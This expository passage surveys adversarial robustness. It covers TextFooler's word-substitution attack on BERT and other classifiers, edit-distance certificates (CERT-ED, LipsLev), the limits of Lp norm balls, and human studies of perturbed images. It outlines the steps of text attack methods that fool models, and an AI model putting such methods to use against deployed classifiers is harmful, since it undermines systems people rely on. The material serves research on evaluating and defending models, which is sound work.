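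2. Take the most influential word and list up to 50 replacements whose word vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. Discard replacements that are a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining word into the sentence and discard it if the sentence is no longer similar enough to the original.
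5. If any surviving replacement changes the model's label, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise, choose the one that lowers the score for the correct label most and go on to the next word in the ranking.

TextFooler greatly reduced the accuracy of the models of the time. On long film reviews from IMDB, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, although TextFooler changed only 6.1% of the words. On single sentences from reviews, it fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, with 16.7% of the words changed. Much of this second drop depended on the ranking. When TextFooler chose the words at random, accuracy on the same sentences fell only to 68.3%.

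Each filter measures something that a program can compute in place of what a reader would judge. Jin and colleagues give an example of each type of error that remains:

| Filter | What it measures | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Word similarity | How close two words are in a space built for finding synonyms | "shows the ransom money" becomes "testify the ransom money" |
| Part of speech | Whether a tagging program puts both words in the same class | "is biking" becomes "is motorcycle" |
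| Sentence similarity | Cosine similarity between vectors that another network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, computes for the two sentences | "a kid is running" becomes "a girl is running" |

The first error comes from a word with several senses and the second from "biking", which can be a noun or a verb. The third is harmless in most tasks but matters in textual entailment, where the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another. If the first sentence says that a kid in a red hat is running, it follows that a kid is running, but not that a girl is.

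The search can also accept a word's opposite as a replacement. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran TextFooler for comparison, it changed "Everyone really likes the newest benefits" to "Nobody really likes the newest benefits". In the sentence about the articles, it replaced "able" with "incapable", producing "not incapable to be searched". Both edits reverse the meaning of the sentence by replacing one word with a grammatically similar one. The model's new answer may well have been correct, but the test counts these edits as successful attacks.

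The sentence filter works less well on short texts. Removing it lowered average similarity from 0.65 to 0.58 on review sentences, but only from 0.45 to 0.44 on SNLI, an entailment dataset with sentences of about eight words. Jin and colleagues explain that the encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in short sentences. In the paper's prose, the filter compares each candidate with the original sentence, but in the pseudocode it compares each candidate with the version edited so far. Under the pseudocode, a series of small changes could each pass the filter but together move the sentence far from the original.

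None of the filters tests whether a person would have written the sentence. In a survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers recognised most texts from this type of attack as altered by a computer.

### Edit distance, meaning and ordinary language

A few variations on one short review show how little edit distance has to do with either meaning or naturalness.

| Text | Word edits from "the film was good" | Character edits | Still a favourable review? | Ordinary English? |
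|---|---|---|---|---|
| the film was goodd | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| the film was bad | 1 | 3 | No | Yes |
| the film was not good | 1 | 4 | No | Yes |
| i enjoyed it | 4 | 15 | Yes | Yes |

Inserting "not" reverses the review with a single word edit. "I enjoyed it" expresses much the same opinion as the original, but it is four word edits away, the maximum for a replacement of four words or fewer. A limit of one word edit therefore allows the reversal but excludes the paraphrase. Counting character edits instead makes the misspelling closest, and the misspelling keeps the original label. But a small character edit can also change the label. Changing one letter turns "The film was not good" into "The film was now good".

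A tester could add a measure of fluency to the search, but that would not ensure that the label stays correct either. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used GPT-2 to compute perplexity, which is higher the less a language model expects a text. "This film is good" scored 137, "This film is bad" 237 and "This film is goodd" 1,045. They warn against using perplexity to judge whether an attack is imperceptible, since the sentence with the opposite meaning scores lower than the one with a harmless typo. The ranking is still correct as a rough measure of naturalness, because "bad" is an ordinary English word and "goodd" is a misspelling.

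### Certificates by deleting words

Edit-distance attacks, like image attacks, can miss an error that exists, so researchers have also looked for proofs that none exists. For images, randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to colour values, which has no direct equivalent for words. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) deletes words at random instead. Each word is deleted with probability p, usually 80–95%, and the model classifies what is left. As with images, this is repeated many times and the most frequent label becomes the prediction.

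Suppose that an attacker replaces r words. A random copy loses all r of these words with probability pʳ, and what remains could equally have come from the original text. Only the other copies can differ, so no label's share of the votes can change by more than 1 − pʳ. In the worst case, the winning label loses that much and the runner-up gains it. If their shares were μ₁ and μ₂, the winner stays ahead as long as μ₁ − μ₂ is greater than 2(1 − pʳ). Solving for r gives the certified radius:

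$$r = \left\lfloor \log_{p}\left(1 - \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{2}\right) \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. Huang and colleagues prove that substitutions are the worst case, so the same radius also covers insertions and deletions. An earlier method covered only substitutions, so its guarantee did not apply if even one word was inserted. The vote shares are estimated from 4,000 random copies, so the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

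The formula also limits the radius to at most 3 words at p = 80%, 6 at 90% or 13 at 95%, even if every copy gets the same vote. Deleting more words raises this limit but leaves the model less text. At 90%, a 231-word film review shrinks to about 23 words.

| Task | p | Accuracy of ordinary model | Accuracy with CERT-ED | Median radius in words | Texts covered at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
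| News topics (AG-News) | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 | more than 10^12 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 | more than 10^14 |
| Spam | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 | more than 10^38 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 | more than 10^37 |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 | more than 10^54 |

For spam and unreliable news, the radius reaches the ceiling of 6 and accuracy falls by less than one percentage point. For film reviews, the median radius is only 2 and accuracy falls by five points. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment can depend on a single adjective or on the presence of "not", whereas fake news is usually apparent from the text as a whole.

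Smoothing also helps beyond the proven radius. Under TextFooler, the ordinary model's accuracy on film reviews was 8%, and the smoothed model's was 54%. The certificates do not explain most of this gain, since TextFooler often changes more than two words of a long review.

### Certificates from a limit on the model's slope

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) take a different approach in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. Their method, LipsLev, works on characters, uses no random sampling and gives a certificate in a single run of the model. It relies on a Lipschitz constant, a number G that limits how far one edit can move the model's output. Let m(S) be the margin, the score of the predicted label minus the score of a rival. If

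$$|m(S) - m(S')| \le G \cdot d(S, S')$$

holds for every other text S′, then no rival can overtake the predicted label within ⌊m(S)/G⌋ edits, taking the smallest such value over all rivals. With a margin of 2.5 and G = 1, for example, the answer is safe for two edits.

LipsLev finds G by computing the most that each layer can magnify a change and multiplying the results. The inner layers hold sequences of vectors instead of characters, so the proof uses an extension of edit distance to such sequences. For a model with ordinary training, the product is far too large. On SST-2 it was between 129 and 2,850, depending on the norm, and LipsLev could not certify any sentences. LipsLev therefore divides each layer's output by the maximum magnification computed for that layer during training, which keeps G at 1 or below.

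This restriction lowers accuracy substantially. On validation sentences from SST-2, the best restricted model was right 67% of the time, compared with 86–89% for the unrestricted ones and about 56% for a model that always gives the same answer. On AG-News, the best model classified 74.80% of unaltered texts correctly, and LipsLev certified 38.80% of texts at one character edit and 13.93% at two.

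At one edit there are few enough neighbours to try them all, so the researchers could measure the AG-News model's true robust accuracy. It was 62.07%, so LipsLev had failed to certify more than a third of the robust texts. Charmer's estimate was close, at 62.20%. Trying every neighbour took 29 seconds per text, compared with about a hundredth of a second for LipsLev, and was too slow to finish at two edits.

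All these models were small, each with one convolutional layer. LipsLev doesn't yet work on transformers, the type of network behind BERT and current chat models, partly because their Lipschitz constant has no upper limit and partly because they group characters into tokens before processing them.

### What an edit-distance certificate covers

Both types of certificate guarantee that the model gives the same answer throughout the ball, but not that the answer is correct. If a classifier labels "the film was good" as favourable with a certified radius of one word, it must also label "the film was not good" as favourable, which is wrong. With deletion smoothing at p = 90%, this happens because the word "not" is missing from nine out of ten copies. The problem is smaller in long reviews, where one negation seldom decides the overall opinion, so a radius of two words may be reasonable there.

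Most texts in the ball have no correct label. The 10^14 texts around a typical film review come almost entirely from inserting or substituting two arbitrary entries from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and few of them make sense. At the character level, most are misspellings that nobody is likely to type. Covering these texts is harmless in itself, and may be what a defender needs against an attacker who can send gibberish. But a certificate fails if even one of them changes the model's answer, so a small radius may be due entirely to strings that no user would write. Even a large radius excludes "i enjoyed it" unless it allows at least four word edits.

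## What a distance limit can and cannot guarantee

Theory and a few simple constructions show when it is a mistake to copy the seed's label to every input in the ball.

### Equal distances, different pictures

Engineers who compress and restore images faced this problem long before anyone attacked a neural network, because they usually measured the damage to an image by its mean squared error. This is the squared L2 distance divided by the number of values, so altered copies of an image with the same error are equally far from it in L2. In *Mean Squared Error*, Wang and Bovik (2009) altered a photograph of Einstein in several ways. Six of the copies had errors between 306 and 313, with pixel values from 0 to 255. One was only a little brighter than the original, while others had obvious blur, speckle or compression damage. Copies shifted slightly sideways had much larger errors of about 870,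 but looked almost as good as the original.

Wang and Bovik traced these failures to four assumptions behind every p-norm:

- The arrangement of the pixels doesn't matter.
- The relationship between the change and the picture doesn't matter.
- The signs of the changes don't matter.
- All pixels are equally important.

Two changes to an image can have the same size under every Lp norm, including L∞, and still look very different. Adding 20 brightness steps to every pixel makes the picture brighter, while adding 20 to some pixels and subtracting 20 from others at random makes it very grainy.

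Stripes give an even more extreme case. Suppose a 32 × 32 picture has vertical stripes, alternately black and white and each one pixel wide. If the picture is shifted sideways by one pixel and the pattern continues at the edge, every column switches between black and white, so all 3,072 values change by 1. The L2 distance is √3072, or about 55.4, the largest possible between two pictures of this size, yet a person would struggle to tell them apart. A plain grey square is only half as far from the original. Wider stripes reduce the distance, but if they are eight pixels wide, the shift still changes four columns, or 384 values. The L2 distance is then 19.6, far above the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5.

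In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured two CIFAR-10 photographs that earlier researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. Both still looked like the originals, but each was an L2 distance of at least 15.83 from its original. Two pictures can therefore look alike without being close under a norm. Sharif and colleagues also showed that closeness does not guarantee similarity, since people misread many pictures that stayed within an L2 distance of 6 or an L∞ distance of 0.1 of the originals. Those limits are much larger than the ones now usual for CIFAR-10, and the researchers acknowledge that smaller limits might be safe.

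Copying an input's label to its perturbed version is safer under some norms than others. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for MNIST digits that have different labels but lie close together. One such pair, a 7 and a 9, were only 3.21 apart in L2. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.25, the limit from the 2014 experiments, moves it 7 in L2, so an L2 limit large enough to allow that change would also allow the 7 to be turned into the 9. L∞ avoids this problem because at least one pixel is ink in one digit and blank in the other. The L∞ distance between the two digits is 0.996, nearly four times the limit, so changing each pixel by at most 0.25 cannot turn one into the other.

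### Too large and too small at once

Even with a carefully chosen ε, one ball can contain inputs with the wrong label and still leave out harmless changes. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from ImageNet. An almost imperceptible change to a photograph of a tennis ball had an L2 size of 24.3. A second change removed the ball so that the picture showed a strawberry instead, and its size was only 23.2, so any L2 limit that allows the first change also allows the second.

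The example establishes the principle but doesn't show that the copied labels in current ImageNet tests are wrong. At the usual L∞ limit of 4/255, a 224 × 224 colour picture can change by at most 6.1 in L2 distance, which is far less than either change in the example.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, a separate paper from the one on adaptive attacks, generalised the argument. For each seed x, they define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that turns it into a valid input with a different label:

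$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : x+\delta \text{ is valid and has a different label}\}$$

Let ε*(x) be the distance from x to the nearest valid input with a different label. If ε is below ε*(x), every valid input in the ball of radius ε around x has the same label as x. But the ball also excludes changes that preserve the label and are large under the norm, and the model may get those wrong. If ε is above ε*(x), the ball contains at least one input on which the model should change its answer.

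Gilmer and colleagues showed that a change can fall far outside the ball without changing which digit an image shows. They attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, which was robust at an L∞ limit of 0.3, by altering only background pixels more than two pixels from the digit's strokes. The digits remained readable, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. The changes were so large that a ball big enough to include them would also contain images of other digits.

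A better measure of distance could help, but a perfect one would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label. With such a distance, a programmer could classify every input correctly by storing one labelled example of each class and giving each new input the label of the nearest example.

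Existing alternatives to norms have similar faults. Structural similarity (SSIM), a score designed to match human judgements of image quality, is 1 for identical pictures. Sharif and colleagues found that slightly rotating and shifting a picture of a horse lowered the score to 0.36. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, while one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it scored 0.77.

### Models that ignore real changes

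Training a model to give the same answer throughout a ball can teach it to ignore changes that alter the correct label. Jacobsen and colleagues call the resulting errors invariance-based adversarial examples. A search for them changes an input until its correct label is different but the model's answer is still the same. In the extreme case, a model gives every input the same answer, which makes it perfectly stable but useless.

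A more realistic case is an MNIST classifier that first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so this step barely affects ordinary accuracy and removes most changes smaller than 0.5. But suppose someone dims the strokes of a 1 from 1.0 to 0.6 and draws the extra strokes of a 4 at 0.4. No pixel has changed by more than 0.4, and a person can see a 4 in two shades of grey, but the conversion turns the picture back into the original 1.

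Tramèr and colleagues used an automated procedure to change one digit into another. They rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images with other labels, found the one closest to the seed, and moved the seed towards it as far as the limit allowed. For L0, they copied only the groups of pixels needed to change the digit. The procedure did not use any model, so they could test every model on the same pictures. They then asked 40 people to label the results and kept those that people read as a different digit. The table shows how often each model agreed with the new label.

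| Model | L0 changes (about 26 pixels) | L∞, 0.3 | L∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Binary-ABS, which reduces pixels to black or white | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| PGD-trained at L∞ 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| PGD-trained at L2 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The robust models did worse than the undefended one in every column, but on small numbers of pictures. At an L∞ limit of 0.3, only about 20 had changed label. In Jacobsen and colleagues' earlier paper, the undefended model also scored 0% at that limit, so the exact gap there is uncertain.

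Models trained at different limits give stronger evidence. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of MNIST models with PGD at L∞ limits from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the training limit rose. A model trained at 0.2 agreed with people less than the undefended model did on pictures changed by 0.3 or more. Robustness did not extend as far beyond the training limit, since a model trained at 0.3 had very little robustness at 0.4.

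Certificates have the same problem. One published defence came with a proof that, for at least 87% of the MNIST test images, the model gives the original image's correct label to every input within an L∞ distance of 0.4. On 100 automatically altered pictures within that limit, the model gave the original image's label to 96% but agreed with people on only 63%. On 50 pictures that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it covers only the original image's label, so the model must be wrong wherever an alteration within the certified distance changes the correct label.

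A model can ignore changes that reverse the correct label and still do well on the ordinary test set. Tramèr and colleagues show how with an example, simplified here. Suppose the correct label is the sign of a feature x₁, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, x₂, is 1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in the world at large. The dataset's creators remove unusual cases, and in the cleaned data x₂ has the same sign as x₁ 99% of the time. A model that uses only x₂ is then right 99% of the time. No change smaller than 1 can reverse the sign of x₂, so the model's robust accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.99 is also 99%. But a change of just over 0.5 to x₁, which is within that limit, reverses the correct label without changing the model's answer.

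MNIST contains features like x₂. The number of bright pixels, for example, is a fairly good sign that a digit is an 8, and it remains one under L∞ changes of 0.4. But drawing a digit with a thicker pen does not make it an 8. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the training images, their robust models agreed with people more often, though still less often than an undefended model did.

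All of these measurements come from MNIST, where models can withstand very large changes. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can fool people and that changes of 32/255 can turn an image of one class into another. Both are at least three times the usual limit of 8/255.

### The data manifold

Besides keeping the right label, a useful test input may need to resemble real data, and most pictures in the ball probably do not. The usual explanation is the manifold hypothesis, which holds that photographs lie on or near a surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. For example, if a fixed camera photographs a clock with a single hand, the pictures differ only in the angle of the hand, so they form a one-dimensional curve in the space of all possible pictures, however many pixels they have.

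If this is right, a random change almost always leads away from the surface. Suppose the surface has 20 dimensions out of 3,072 and is nearly flat within the ball. The part of a random change that lies along the surface is then typically about √(20/3072), or 8%, of the change's length. A typical picture in the L2 ball is therefore about 0.997ε away from the surface. PGD does not choose changes at random, but nothing in its objective keeps it near the surface.

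This argument has limits. Real cameras add some noise to every pixel, so the surface has some thickness, and a small enough ball could fit inside it. A classifier can also make errors on points that lie on the surface. Jacobsen and colleagues studied an artificial task in which the data lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and each point is labelled by its sphere. Their classifier ignored 10 of the 500 coordinates but was right on nearly 100% of random test points. Even so, a search could move any point on the outer sphere towards the ignored coordinates, passing only through other possible data points on that sphere, until the classifier assigned it to the inner one.

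The concentration of real data also affects the claim that adversarial examples are unavoidable. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a result that holds for any classifier, however it works. Take a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of all possible pictures, and draw a random picture from that class. The classifier either gets it wrong or makes an error within L2 distance ε of it, with probability at least

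$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

Here U is the class's highest probability density, compared with a density of 1 for pictures made of uniform random noise. If the class consists of such noise, then U = 1, and at ε = 0.5 the probability is at least 93%. But once U exceeds about 15, the bound at that limit is negative and guarantees nothing. U is enormous for real images because their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The theorem therefore does not show that robust classification of photographs is impossible at the usual limits.

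A large number of pixels does not by itself make a task fragile. Shafahi and colleagues imagined replacing every MNIST pixel with a square block of identical pixels. In a 56 × 56 version, all L2 distances between digits double, and so does the change needed to fool the best possible classifier. This version has 3,136 values, slightly more than a CIFAR-10 picture, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers they tested were much easier to fool. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

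### How large a network's classes are

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, apply the idea of dimension to the network instead of the data. For a class such as "cat", they consider every possible picture that the network gives that label with more than 90% confidence. They sample this region by starting with uniform random noise and changing it step by step to raise the network's confidence until it passes 90%.

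They estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λᵢ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These distances become more alike as the dimension rises. The second neighbour is typically 3.5% farther away than the first in 20 dimensions and 0.14% farther in 500.

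For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, a standard network's class regions had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Samples from these standard networks looked like noise to people.

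These numbers measure spread more than dimension in the strict sense. A network's confidence varies continuously with the picture, so if it is above 90% for one picture, it is also above 90% for all pictures close enough to that one. The regions where confidence is above 90% therefore have all 3,072 dimensions, in robust and fragile networks alike. The same is true of the set of pictures that people would call cats, because a cat photograph changed imperceptibly in any direction still shows a cat. The participation ratio also gives little weight to small variations. If ten directions have a variance of 1 and the other 3,062 have a variance of 0.0001 each, the ratio is only 10.6. The photographs' low score therefore does not mean that they have no variation in other directions.

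A toy model links dimension to fragility. Salvatore and colleagues replace a class region with a d-dimensional ellipsoid centred on a random point in the space of D-valued pictures, and calculate the average squared L2 distance from another random picture to it:

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each adds an average of 1/6 to the squared distance, because that is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. In the other d directions, the picture is typically √(d/6) from the ellipsoid's centre, and the ellipsoid covers about R of that distance. For D = 3,072 and the radii the researchers chose, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional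 one.

The calculation shows that a random picture is usually closer to an ellipsoid with more dimensions, if the radii are comparable. This does not establish that a real photograph has an error within the usual limits, because a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, or 14 times the L2 limit of 0.5, and real class regions may not resemble ellipsoids.

The evidence from real networks is correlational. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had class regions with lower estimated dimensions. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, still far above that of photographs. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, samples from the classes with the lowest ratios included a recognisable horse, dog and deer. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, and none of the samples were recognisable.

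This pattern fits the theory that large class regions cause adversarial examples, but it could also arise because robust networks are less confident in general. Their average confidence on test images that they classify correctly is 60–70%, while standard networks often average 95% or more. A 90% threshold therefore selects images that are more unusual for a robust network than for a standard one, which could lower the robust network's estimated dimension. The researchers also found that samples from lower-dimensional regions were farther from their starting noise, but part of this correlation is built into the method. If the search has to change the noise only slightly, the samples are still almost pure noise, which has a very high participation ratio. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to shrink these regions, so the study cannot show whether doing so would make a network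 more robust.

Even without a causal link, the samples show that standard networks differ from human vision in confidently assigning everyday labels to huge numbers of pictures that people see as noise. They are not evidence of how often a system will encounter such pictures.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Someone who accepts all of this can still defend robustness within a small norm ball as necessary for a good model, though not sufficient. The argument is that a model clearly has a fault if it changes its answer when nobody can see a difference in the input. Gilmer and colleagues, who criticize the method, agree that a sufficiently small change under any of these norms leaves an input indistinguishable from the original.

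The argument is sound only if every input in the ball keeps the seed's label. Suppose the aim is for the model to be right on every input that has a correct label.

| Contents of the ball | Must a correct model give one answer throughout? |
|---|---|
| Every input keeps the seed's label | Yes |
| Some inputs have no correct label, and the rest keep the seed's | Only on the inputs that have a label |
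| Some valid inputs have a different label | No, giving one answer throughout would be an error |

Text often falls into the last row, because a one-word edit, such as inserting "not", can reverse the meaning of a short review. For images, the first row applies if ε is small enough, but a single limit for the whole test set has to be small enough for every seed. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than others. If two seeds with different labels are no more than 2ε apart, their balls overlap, and no model can give both labels to a picture in the overlap, which rules out that limit. Goodfellow's 7 and 9 are 3.21 apart in L2, so no model can be robust on both at a limit above about 1.6. Tramèr and colleagues tested one model that had been trained at a limit of 2.

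Passing this check doesn't prove that a limit is safe. Under L∞, the same two digits are 0.996 apart, so balls of radius 0.4 around them don't overlap. Yet people gave different labels to many digits altered within that limit. The dataset contains few ambiguous digits, so the distances between its images are weak evidence of where labels change.

At the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, the first row is much more plausible, but it may not hold for every seed, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people misclassify about one in ten of AutoAttack's images. A tester can lower ε to make the labels more likely to be correct, but the test then covers fewer inputs and, as Sharif and colleagues point out, the search may no longer find any errors.

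Even when every label in the ball is safe, a network needs robustness only to classify all of those inputs correctly. It can be highly accurate on ordinary data without being robust. The standard network in Salvatore and colleagues' study classified almost 95% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, although its robust accuracy was 0%. Its errors within the ball are real, but they affect a system in use only if something, such as camera noise or an attacker, supplies the inputs that cause them.

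## Experiments in which people judge distance-bounded inputs

Whether a frog still looks like a frog after a change of 8/255 depends on human vision, and the effect of a swapped word depends on how people read. Calculating the norm of a change cannot establish either, so several groups of researchers have shown altered pictures and texts to people. The results depend heavily on the attack and on the question people were asked.

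### Noticing the change

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to spot altered photographs of birds. Each participant judged five versions of each of ten photographs, one unaltered and four produced by attacks with L∞ limits of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants almost always missed the changes at 1/255, but they spotted more than half at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255.

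The usual limit for ImageNet is 4/255, so changes of the standard size are often perceptible to someone looking for them. The evidence is less direct for CIFAR-10, where the limit is 8/255, because the bird photographs had 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture. The task was also easier than it would be in ordinary life, because participants had seen examples of altered pictures beforehand, four-fifths of the pictures were altered, and the same bird appeared several times, which allowed comparisons.

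A standard network without adversarial training identified the species in 73.72% of the unaltered photographs, but in only 0.15% after AutoAttack changed them by up to 1/255, the smallest limit used. People rarely notice changes of this size, so these errors inside a small norm ball are real faults.

Redgrave and Czajka infer that small changes are more dangerous than large ones wherever a human operator might spot a tampered picture. A change can be visible without altering the label, as when faint speckle covers a picture of a sparrow. Redgrave and Czajka did not ask participants to name the birds, so their results don't show whether the larger changes altered any labels.

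### Labels after AutoAttack

Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to label CIFAR-10 pictures altered within the usual limit of 8/255. AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, had fooled their best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures, for a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Three people assigned one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to each of these altered pictures and marked their confidence as low or high. They then labelled the unaltered versions in the same way. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, was a fourth rater of the altered pictures.

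The three people labelled about 64% of the altered pictures correctly on average, and GPT-4 labelled 44%. The people's average was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, and each person's score was at least 21% lower.

The researchers then judged that a picture still fitted its original label if at least two of the four raters had labelled it correctly, or if one had done so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 pictures passed and 727 failed. For 39% of the 727, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the model. Bartoldson and colleagues call all 727 "invalid", but a picture that people confidently read as a bird is still a valid CIFAR-10 picture, even though it no longer fits its seed's label. The others showed no clear object.

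| | All 10,000 pictures | Without the 727 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People's estimated accuracy | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The model's 79.49% is its 7,371 correct answers divided by the 9,273 remaining pictures. The estimates for people assume that people would have labelled all 7,371 of those pictures correctly, although nobody checked this. The 90.46% figure does not measure human robustness, because the attack targeted the model. An attack that targeted people might mislead them more often.

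The attack did not cause all of the human errors. The raters also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, which suggests that many of these pictures were already hard to identify. If they would have made the same mistakes without the attack, it accounts for only about 6 of the 9.5 percentage points by which people fell short of 100%. The rule for removing pictures also does not separate errors caused by the attack from other errors, since it discards a picture that nobody could identify even before the attack. The rule can also be too lenient, because it keeps a picture that two people mislabelled if the third was right and confident.

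All three raters were members of the research team and knew what the project was about. The researchers acknowledge that three is a small number and have put some of the pictures online as a quiz so that others can add to the estimates. A larger group of independent raters could substantially change the figure of 727.

Even with these uncertainties, the results indicate that copied labels made the model look worse than it was, since more than a quarter of its recorded failures were on pictures that had arguably lost their label. But the model still failed on about one in five of the pictures that passed the check (1,902 failures), and people did much better on those pictures. Wrong labels therefore explain only part of the gap between robust and ordinary accuracy.

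The problem may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues give an example of a ten-step attack, of the type used in adversarial training, that turned an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, although the training label would still have been "horse".

### Attacks guided by robust models

The type of model under attack matters a great deal. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used PGD to alter photographs, guided by networks that shared an architecture but differed in training. One had ordinary training and the others had adversarial training. On Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, 119 people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of nine animal groups, such as dog, bird or crab.

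With an L2 limit of 30, changes made using an ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers. When the changes were made using a network trained to resist L2 changes of up to 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When the researchers chose the new class in advance, people picked it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real picture of the chosen class, up to the same limit, had no such effect.

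Participants could not answer "I can't tell", so they would also have given wrong answers if the changes had merely made the pictures unrecognisable, but they would not have chosen the targeted class so often. The method also worked on other starting pictures, with people choosing the intended class 55% of the time for miscellaneous photographs from the internet and 70% for pictures that began as random noise. Varying the viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference, so the effect does not seem to depend on an unusually brief glimpse.

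An L2 change of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs, and people still recognise the object after random changes of that size. But spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour picture, it changes each colour value by about 20/255, which is five times the usual ImageNet limit. The experiment therefore does not show that labels change in standard ImageNet tests.

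A robust network ignores much of the fine noise that fools an ordinary one, so an attack has to alter features that people also use, such as the outline of an ear or the texture of fur. This may explain why Bartoldson and colleagues found so many changed labels on CIFAR-10. Gaziv and colleagues found that people needed about twice as much change as robust networks to make errors at the same rate, a much smaller gap than between people and ordinary networks. If this pattern holds generally, copied labels would become less reliable as the models under test become more robust, and robust accuracy would be least trustworthy for the models at the top of a leaderboard.

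### Glimpses and forced choices

Changes computed from ordinary networks can also mislead people, but the effects are smaller. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about 0.07 seconds each, followed by flashing patterns that cut short further visual processing. The participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers could not compute gradients through a human brain, so they attacked ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitated the blur at the edge of human vision. They allowed changes of up to 32/255, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit.

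Any added pattern might make a picture harder to recognise at a glance, so as a control the researchers turned some of the patterns upside down before adding them. This kept the patterns' size and texture but removed their effect on the networks. Most participants were less accurate with the original patterns than with the inverted ones, including 22 of the 35 who judged cats and dogs. In another test, neither answer was correct. For example, participants might see an aeroplane altered so that networks classified it as a dog, and then have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the attack's target class more often than chance would predict.

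Elsayed and colleagues considered these changes label-preserving because the pictures generally look right to someone with unlimited time. They supported this mainly by inviting readers to look at the examples. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) provide a better check in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. People with unlimited time to distinguish cats from dogs were wrong on 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of the control pictures, so the attack left most labels correct but may have changed a few.

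A change of up to 32/255 guided by ordinary networks raised people's error rate by less than five percentage points, whereas after a change of up to 8/255 guided by a robust model, about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures no longer fit their labels. The pictures and tasks differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the size of a change seems to be a poor predictor of its effect on people unless one also knows which model guided the search.

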